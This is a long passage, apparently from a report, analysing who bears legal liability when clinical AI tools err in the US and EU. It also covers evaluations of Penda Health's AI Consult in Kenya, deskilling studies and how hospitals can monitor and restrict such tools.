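Here the software finds nothing and neither does the radiologist. An expert later sees the clot on the same images.

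An American court would ask whether a competent radiologist should have seen the clot. The software's agreement doesn't excuse a careless reading, but it may help persuade a jury that the clot was hard to see. If it was, the radiologist may not be liable, and the hospital then has nothing to pay on her behalf. A claim against the software's maker needs more than one miss. It would be much stronger with evidence that the software often failed on a particular type of scan, and that the maker knew and gave no warning.

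The maker's liability also depends on how the tool reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that had gone through the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI tools go through an easier review based on similarity to an existing device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had largely allowed claims over devices reviewed that way.

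In Europe, the patient will have an easier claim against the maker if the new directive covers the product. When a court judges a product meant to prevent damage, it has to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The patient can argue that a clot detector exists to prevent this injury. The maker can reply that it promised to catch 90% of clots and nobody was entitled to expect more. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided between these arguments.

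If the court finds a defect, the radiologist's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. Suppose the damage is €1 million and the court holds the radiologist 70% responsible and the maker 30%. The patient can claim the full €1 million from the maker, which may then try to recover €700,000 from the radiologist or hospital under national law. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the maker would owe 30%, and the patient would have to collect the rest from the other defendants.

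### The system gave wrong advice and the clinician followed it

Now suppose the clinician suspects a clot and asks a generative system. It replies that a clot is unlikely without recent surgery and suggests a strained muscle. The patient has mentioned her knee operation, but it isn't in the record the system received. The clinician accepts the answer and doesn't order a D-dimer test.

A doctor who follows an AI tool's advice after hearing the fact that made it wrong is in a weak legal position on both sides of the Atlantic. She would have a better defence if the advice had been plausible given everything a competent clinician would have known. Her hospital may have to answer for her mistake, and also for its own if it offered the tool without testing it. A hospital that ignores doctors' widespread use of unapproved chatbots could face a similar accusation.

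An American maker of an AI tool might defend itself with the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed mainly for drugs and devices. The doctrine usually lets a maker meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The maker might also argue that its system supplied information and that information isn't a product.

Courts have given that second argument some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a case about a newspaper health tip that told readers to leave horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

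Unlike a book, an AI tool can analyse a patient's record and write a new answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide, an American trial judge let product liability claims over a chatbot's design proceed, but the ruling was preliminary and didn't concern medicine. In Europe, the new directive favours patients by treating AI providers as manufacturers, though a provider could still rely on the exclusion for information. The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on how to separate software from information in a chatbot's answer.

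### The tool acted alone

In the last version, software reads the scan as clear and the hospital sends the woman home without clinician review.

No clinician judged her scan, so her lawyer will look at the earlier decisions to choose the software, set its threshold and use it autonomously for lung clots. A doctor who approved those decisions or agreed to supervise the tool could be sued, but the hospital is the more natural defendant. An American court can't treat the software as a negligent doctor, because it isn't a legal person. A claim against the maker would again require a defect. Courts haven't established whether to compare the tool with a competent radiologist, other software or the maker's own claims. The maker of the eye-screening tool IDx-DR avoided some of this uncertainty by promising to accept liability for the tool's errors.

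The European directive suits this version better because the patient doesn't need to find a careless person. She still has to establish a defect, with the help of the presumptions if necessary. Her claim against the hospital depends on national law. In a 2011 case about a heated mattress that burned a surgical patient in Besançon, the Court of Justice held that the old product directive didn't cover hospitals that merely use defective equipment, and it allowed France to hold the hospital liable without fault under its own law. The same approach probably survives under the new directive, but the court hasn't applied it to AI.

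Once the AI Act's duties apply, someone must be able to monitor a high-risk system and stop it. These duties don't necessarily require a clinician to review every case, since oversight has to be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy.

### What mock jurors decided

There are few rulings on these cases, but experiments with mock jurors offer some evidence of how Americans might judge them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each person in a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended standard or non-standard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged the physician's decision.

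When the system recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably if they accepted the advice. When it recommended something unusual, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not get a similar benefit. Participants seem to have valued both standard care and agreement with the AI system. The researchers concluded that liability law is unlikely to discourage physicians from using such systems and may even encourage them to do so.

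That conclusion is less comforting for doctors who disagree with a tool they use. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues studied that situation in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist had no AI, in some the AI had also missed the problem, and in others the AI had caught it.

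In the brain bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, compared with about 73% when the AI had caught the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, 50% sided with the patient, which was not significantly lower than with no AI. The lung cancer results followed the same pattern. An AI tool can therefore hurt the radiologist's defence by being right more than it helps by being wrong. Participants who learned how often the AI made mistakes were less inclined to blame the radiologist, at least in the brain bleed case.

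The participants read short summaries alone, without hearing competing experts or deliberating with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims end without a verdict. The results apply even less to Europe, where judges usually decide such cases, but they are still relevant to how American lawyers value a settlement and to what doctors fear.

### How fear of a lawsuit changes the use of a tool

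Suppose a radiologist carefully reviews and dismisses an AI tool's flags on 100 patients, and is right about 95. Those 95 avoided needless treatment and have no reason to contact a lawyer, but the other five may sue, each with a record showing that the software had found the problem.

A radiologist who understands this may start accepting flags she believes are false. If she accepts all 100, she catches the five clots but exposes 95 people to further tests or to blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. That might be the right choice for some diseases, but she should make it by comparing the harms to patients, not by considering her own legal risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, fear of legal consequences would raise *a*, the share of correct advice she accepts, but lower *b*, the share of cases in which she keeps her own correct view.

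Other clinicians may avoid opening the tool so that it leaves no record of a disagreement. That protects them only while courts consider the tool optional. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although their profession didn't normally test people her age. The ruling was unusual, and courts have not established a similar duty to use AI. If a tool becomes cheap, accurate and common, a patient's lawyer could likewise argue that not using it was negligent.

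Asking clinicians for a short reason with each override also helps to reduce these distortions, especially if the hospital keeps its own figures on false alarms. A note such as "Breathing blur, vessel clear on the next slices" is a better defence than no recorded reason. The figures would let an expert explain to a court that clinicians there reasonably dismiss similar flags every day.

### The liability-sink argument

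Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could absorb the legal risk of AI tools' makers, as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer chip. Usually the tool makes a recommendation and the clinician decides, so the patient sues the clinician, even if the clinician had no practical way of knowing that the recommendation was wrong. The paper focuses on Britain, but the argument applies wherever a clinician has to approve a tool's output.

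The experiments on automation bias support this objection, since training and explanations often failed to protect clinicians from bad advice. So does the FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions. The agency assumes that a clinician in a hurry can't independently review the basis for the software's recommendation, yet a court may still hold her responsible for the result. When a clinician can't check the software's answer, her approval gives the patient little protection and lets the maker blame her for errors.

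One argument for holding clinicians liable is that only they see the patient. The software's maker can't know that a patient limped into the room or mentioned an operation. If clinicians weren't liable for decisions they made with software, they would have less reason to ask extra questions. Patients also need someone who can explain a decision to them and change it.

This reply is convincing for errors that contact with the patient could reveal, but much weaker for software that finds heart disease in heart-tracing patterns cardiologists can't see. Under a fairer rule, a clinician's liability would depend on whether a competent colleague with the same information and time could have recognised the particular error. Negligence law allows for this, because the standard of care depends on the circumstances. But she may have to go through years of litigation to get an answer, so critics also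 want to change who pays.

### Ways to move the cost

A hospital can negotiate an indemnity clause, in which the maker promises to cover losses that its tool causes, but the protection depends on the clause's terms. If the clause limits payment to a year's fees of $200,000 and a claim costs $1.5 million, the hospital must pay the remaining $1.3 million. The contract should also specify whether the clause covers staff as well as the hospital, and what happens if a clinician used the tool outside its instructions. Small clinics have little power to demand such terms. In the EU, the new directive prevents makers from limiting their liability to injured patients by contract, but a maker and a hospital can generally still agree how to divide the cost.

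Under enterprise liability, the hospital or health system answers for the injury in place of the individual clinician. Similar arrangements already exist. Patients harmed by negligent staff at American veterans' hospitals sue the federal government, and English NHS trusts cover the negligence of the clinicians they employ. Enterprise liability makes sense for AI because the hospital chooses the tool and decides how much time clinicians have to review it. But it could tempt a hospital to discipline clinicians who override the tool, so it works best if they keep the right to disagree. Professional regulators could still act against a reckless doctor.

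Makers can also buy insurance that pays patients when their tools cause harm. An insurer that charges more for error-prone tools would give makers a financial reason to measure and reduce errors. But new tools have little claims history, so insurers may have to guess at the price. A bad software update could also injure patients at hundreds of hospitals in the same week, whereas one doctor's mistakes usually affect patients in one place. Reed Smith advises companies to review their insurance before the new directive applies and to specify in their contracts who is responsible for safety updates.

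Liability for an error should depend on the tool's role. When a tool acts autonomously, its maker and the hospital should share the cost of an error, because no clinician had a chance to prevent it. The maker of a generative system that answers open questions will probably resist unlimited liability for uses it never tested. The hospital could then restrict the system to the uses the maker is willing to insure, or accept the remaining risk itself.

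### Making sure someone repairs the fault

None of these payments requires anyone to find out why the error happened. If a medical device may have caused a death, an American hospital must report it to the FDA and the maker within ten working days. It must also report serious injuries, normally to the maker. These rules don't cover software that doesn't count as a device, so a hospital that uses such software should have a contract that requires errors to be reported and requires the maker to investigate them and warn other customers. In Europe, the AI Act will require hospitals to tell the maker immediately about a serious incident, and then tell the authorities.

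One named person in the hospital should be able to switch the tool off without waiting for a committee. Anyone investigating an error will need the software version, the exact input, the output and the time the clinician saw it. With a generative system, the input includes everything the clinician typed, because any opinion she included may have changed the output.

Clinicians are more likely to report mistakes if the investigation is separate from discipline. American law protects some safety reports from use in lawsuits, but only if the hospital collects them through a recognised system. The reports should include errors that harmed nobody. If a radiologist dismisses an AI tool's correct warning of a clot and a colleague notices the clot an hour later, the patient is treated and the case never reaches court, but a later patient may be harmed if nobody catches the same mistake.

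## Testing the arrangement on real patients

Error reports cover only the mistakes that someone notices. To find out whether patients do better or worse overall, a hospital has to test the tool together with the clinicians who use it. It can do this in four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The tool processes the hospital's own records, but clinicians don't see the output | How often it is right on local patients, and how many alerts it would raise | What clinicians would do with the output |
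| Supervised pilot | Clinicians use the tool while reviewers check their cases | Practical faults, and whether clinicians follow good and bad advice | Whether patients do better than they would without it |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which clinicians or clinics get the tool | The average effect on care and, with enough patients, on health | Rare harms, slow effects, the effect of later versions |
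| Monitoring | The tool is in general use and the hospital keeps measuring | Changes over time, and some rare harms | What caused a change, since there is no comparison group |

AI Consult, a generative system in Kenyan clinics, has gone through some version of each stage, though not in this order.

### A background checker in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a physician. Whenever the officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, AI Consult sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick then means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can open. A red pop-up is a warning the officer must acknowledge before going on but can still disregard.

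NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert from the AI tool about his fast heart rate prompted her to check his heart. She heard a sound that can indicate a heart defect and referred him to a specialist. This is one example of how the tool can help, and it doesn't establish how often that happens.

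### Silent running

In early 2025, Penda ran AI Consult for all its clinicians but showed the alerts to only about half of them. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared the final colour of each alert, whether or not the clinician saw it, with physicians' ratings of the visit notes. The alerts were informative, but a green one did not rule out an error. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the diagnosis alert ended red, 35.3% of those where it ended yellow and 20.5% of those where it ended green.

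The colours had no clear relationship to errors in the choice of tests (29.4% for red, 32.5% for yellow and 30.7% for green). A hospital that found this during silent running could fix or remove those alerts before they interrupted anyone.

Running a tool silently on current patients raises an ethical problem because clinicians don't see its warnings. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. The silent version had recorded several red alerts indicating a need for closer examination of the heart and lungs. Nobody can know whether the patient would have lived if the clinician had seen the alerts. A hospital can avoid this problem by starting with past records, whose outcomes it already knows. Before moving on to current patients, it should decide who will read the most urgent warnings and when that person will step in.

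### The pilot

Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in 2024. Penda's own quality team checked 100 cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough information to judge.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review of the same version. A panel of physicians examined 1,469 records and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, a random sample of 99 records would almost certainly have included some, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards of harm. A hospital should therefore have outsiders review at least part of its pilot.

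The panel judged that clinicians had fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 cases and partly adopted it in 42. Yet in 62% of all records, clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool, even though the panel had safety concerns about 37% of the initial notes. Bad advice seems to have influenced clinicians more than good advice did. But in 37 of the harmful replies, the tool had left out a serious possible diagnosis. If the clinician hadn't thought of it either, her final note would match the reply even though she hadn't followed it. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice, though the review had no comparison group.

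Testing the second version exposed more practical faults. The designers first considered checking each record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. In one early design, acknowledging a red alert could set off another. The tool also became too slow once many clinicians were using it at once, and Penda had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

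### The 2025 study and its developers

The study by Korom and colleagues covered 39,849 visits according to its abstract, although its two groups add up to 39,579. The researchers had 108 physicians rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

These reductions are relative, and the starting error rates were very high. The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that the unusually high baseline and the non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

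OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, paid for the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Several authors worked for OpenAI, and others worked for Penda, which had developed the tool. The raters didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult, or even that the study was about AI, which is good protection against favouritism.

A remaining problem is that the raters judged notes rather than care. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 without the tool. A fuller note could earn a better rating even if the patient received the same treatment.

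In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then began coaching only the clinicians who had the tool, and showed each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The reduction afterwards was 12.7%. This later figure measures the tool and the coaching together, so a hospital that buys only the software may get the smaller effect.

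In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the calls. Patients' behaviour after a visit was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), and may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted.

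### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later, stronger test at the same clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

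The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool judged each reported event.

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this corresponds to an estimated risk about 23% lower with the tool.

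An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen. Treatment fails more often at the first clinic, perhaps because its patients are sicker.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 75 of 2,500 fail (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 fail (4.0%) |
| Second clinic | 9 of 1,500 fail (0.6%) | 20 of 2,500 fail (0.8%) |
| Both | 84 of 4,000 fail (2.1%) | 80 of 4,000 fail (2.0%) |

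The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but its overall failure rate is higher because most of its patients come from the first clinic. Something similar probably happened in Kenya. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, so the groups were very uneven in size within clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 1,088 and 401. The adjusted figure is a fairer comparison because it accounts for these differences.

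The trial doesn't establish that the tool reduces treatment failures. Michigan Public (2026) reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. That is the adjusted estimate, and its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool. The interval does make it unlikely that the tool halves treatment failures, which is the effect the researchers designed the trial to detect. Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare to compare (14 patients with the tool and 17 without).

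### Better plans, same health

In the trial, care did get better ratings when the officer had AI Consult. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. These ratings measure the process of care, while treatment failure is an outcome. Ranji raised this gap between process and outcome as an objection to autonomous AI.

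The process may have improved less than the ratings suggest. The researchers found no significant difference in several specific actions, such as using antibiotics correctly for fever or starting treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. These comparisons were small (the one on fever had only 315 patients), so they could have missed a real improvement.

Officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their responses unjustified in 71.6% of cases. At most 82 of the 232 pieces of advice that officers ignored could have been ones the panel did not rate as safe and appropriate, so officers ignored sound advice at least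 150 times.

The panel may have been too harsh on some of them, because an officer can know things that aren't in the record, such as which drugs the patient can afford. In the 2025 study, one clinician complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even after she recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. But such cases would have to be very common to explain a figure of 71.6%.

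Many patients would also have recovered whatever treatment plan they were given. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the study, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with common conditions, some of which clear up without treatment. Suppose treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, and a better plan could have helped only ten of them. If the tool prevents three of those ten failures, the failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.7%. That gain would be worthwhile for a tool that cost four cents per patient, but it would be very hard to detect.

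### How many patients a trial needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, which they call 80% power. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, the number of patients in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.017 × 0.983) ÷ (0.020 − 0.017)² ≈ 31,600

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference the trial has to detect. If the tool's effect were half as large, the trial would need about four times as many patients.

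The two groups together would have about 63,200 patients. But an officer's habits affect all of her patients, so 90 patients who see the same officer provide less information than 90 who each see a different one. If this clustering raises the required number by 45%, the trial needs more than 91,000 patients. The Kenyan researchers had assumed a 50% increase, which would bring the total to about 95,000. They had planned for 9,000 patients because they hoped failures would fall from 2% to 1%. Michigan Public reports that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

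No single clinic can run a trial of this size, but several hospital networks could do it together. A hospital could also study higher-risk patients. If treatment fails for 20% of these patients and the tool reduces that to 17%, the relative improvement is the same, but each group needs only about 2,600 patients before allowing for clustering. The result would apply only to patients at similarly high risk.

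If neither is possible, a hospital can measure the process of care, preferably through actions it can verify outside the notes. For example, it can check laboratory and pharmacy records to see whether a patient had the right test and collected the right drug. Clinicians in both groups should also get the same coaching, so that the comparison measures the tool's effect.

### Slow effects on skill

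A trial that follows each patient for 14 days can't show how years of using a tool affect clinicians. Sánchez reviews the best-known warning, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study covered four Polish centres that had begun to use AI marks during colonoscopy. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

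The fall may have happened because the 19 doctors came to rely on the marks and looked less carefully without them. But the researchers didn't randomise anything, so the patients, the season or an existing trend could also explain it. The fall remained after an adjustment for recorded differences, but that adjustment can't rule out all of these explanations.

A later Norwegian study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

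| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but the study couldn't show that they kept any of that gain.

This is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI in the last phase, whereas the Polish centres had made it part of routine care. Doctors may behave differently when they expect to have AI again the next day than when they know it has gone.

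The Kenyan clinicians may have learned from their tool. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult and hardly changed among those without it. The clinicians with the tool may have become better clinicians or just learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts, and the study didn't test them without the tool.

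Hospitals could protect skills by having clinicians do some cases without AI. Sánchez proposes regular checks of unassisted performance but describes them as a research question, because nobody knows how often to do them or how large a change they could detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, a department would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies in each period. That is far too many to judge one doctor, and some of those patients might lose the benefit of the AI. For scans, a department can avoid this risk to patients by testing clinicians on old cases with known answers.

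### What to monitor

Most warning signs have more than one possible meaning, so a hospital has to look at individual cases before it acts on them.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Clinicians reject very little | The tool is accurate, or they have stopped checking |
| Overrides | Clinicians reject a lot | The tool is often wrong, or there are too many alerts to read |
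| Missed cases | Serious disease turns up in patients the tool didn't flag | The tool misses a type of case, or the record lacked the key fact |
| Results by patient group | One group has more errors or worse outcomes | The tool works less well for them, or their care was already worse |
| Time per case | Visits get shorter | The tool saves work, or clinicians accept its answers unread |
| Time per case | Visits get longer | Clinicians are acting on good advice, or clearing useless alerts |
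| Model version | Results change after an update | The new version behaves differently, or something else changed that week |

An override rate means little until someone checks which alerts were correct. Suppose two clinics each get 100 alerts, 90 of them correct, and each clinic overrides 20. Clinicians at the first clinic override nine of the ten wrong alerts and 11 correct ones. Clinicians at the second override one wrong alert and 19 correct ones. Both clinics have a 20% override rate, but the second follows nine of the ten wrong alerts. Outside reviewers can tell the two apart by judging a random sample of both accepted and overridden alerts.

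The sample should also include cases without any alert, because clinicians can rely on the absence of an alert. Sánchez cites a small laboratory study that included breast-screening scans on which the AI had missed the cancer. On those scans, readers typically found 71% of cancers unaided but only 39% with AI. At Penda, raters found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment.

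Good average results can also hide harm to one group. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that selected patients for extra care. The software used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it missed many Black patients who needed help. When the researchers simulated a version based on illness, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

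A hospital may need years of data or help from other hospitals to measure how a tool affects small groups of patients. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the Kenyan analysis were over 55. At a failure rate of 2%, about three of them would have a treatment failure, too few to show whether the tool helps or harms older people.

The trial also tested only one version of GPT-4o, from May 2025, with one set of instructions. A hospital should keep a fixed set of past cases and test every update on them before clinicians use it. The set should include cases the old version got wrong and cases it got right, since an update can fix some errors and introduce others.

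### When to narrow the tool's role

A hospital should decide how many errors will trigger action before the tool goes into general use, while nobody has a result to defend. Suppose it audits 200 cases without alerts every month and expects the tool to have missed a serious problem in four of them. Chance alone would produce seven or more misses about one month in nine, so seven should prompt a larger audit. Ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 100, which is a good reason to restrict the tool while someone investigates. A single serious error should be enough to trigger action, whatever the monthly count, if its cause is likely to recur, such as a wrong dose for every child below a certain weight.

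The restriction should match the fault. If only the alerts about tests are uninformative, the hospital can switch those off and keep the rest. If the tool works badly for pregnant patients, clinicians can stop using it for them. If clinicians follow its wrong diagnoses too readily, the system can go back to criticising their diagnoses instead of proposing its own. If a tool that acts alone misses more cases than the limit allows, clinicians should immediately go back to reviewing its work. If there aren't enough clinicians to do so, the hospital should stop using the tool for that task.

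Sometimes the problem is how clinicians use the tool. If they ignore correct alerts, as many did in Kenya, removing the tool would prevent the errors it causes but also lose the help it could give. The hospital should first find out why they ignore the alerts, then try fewer alerts, more time or coaching. If harmful advice still gets past clinicians more often than the tool prevents harm, the hospital should return the tool to silent running until a repaired version passes the same tests.
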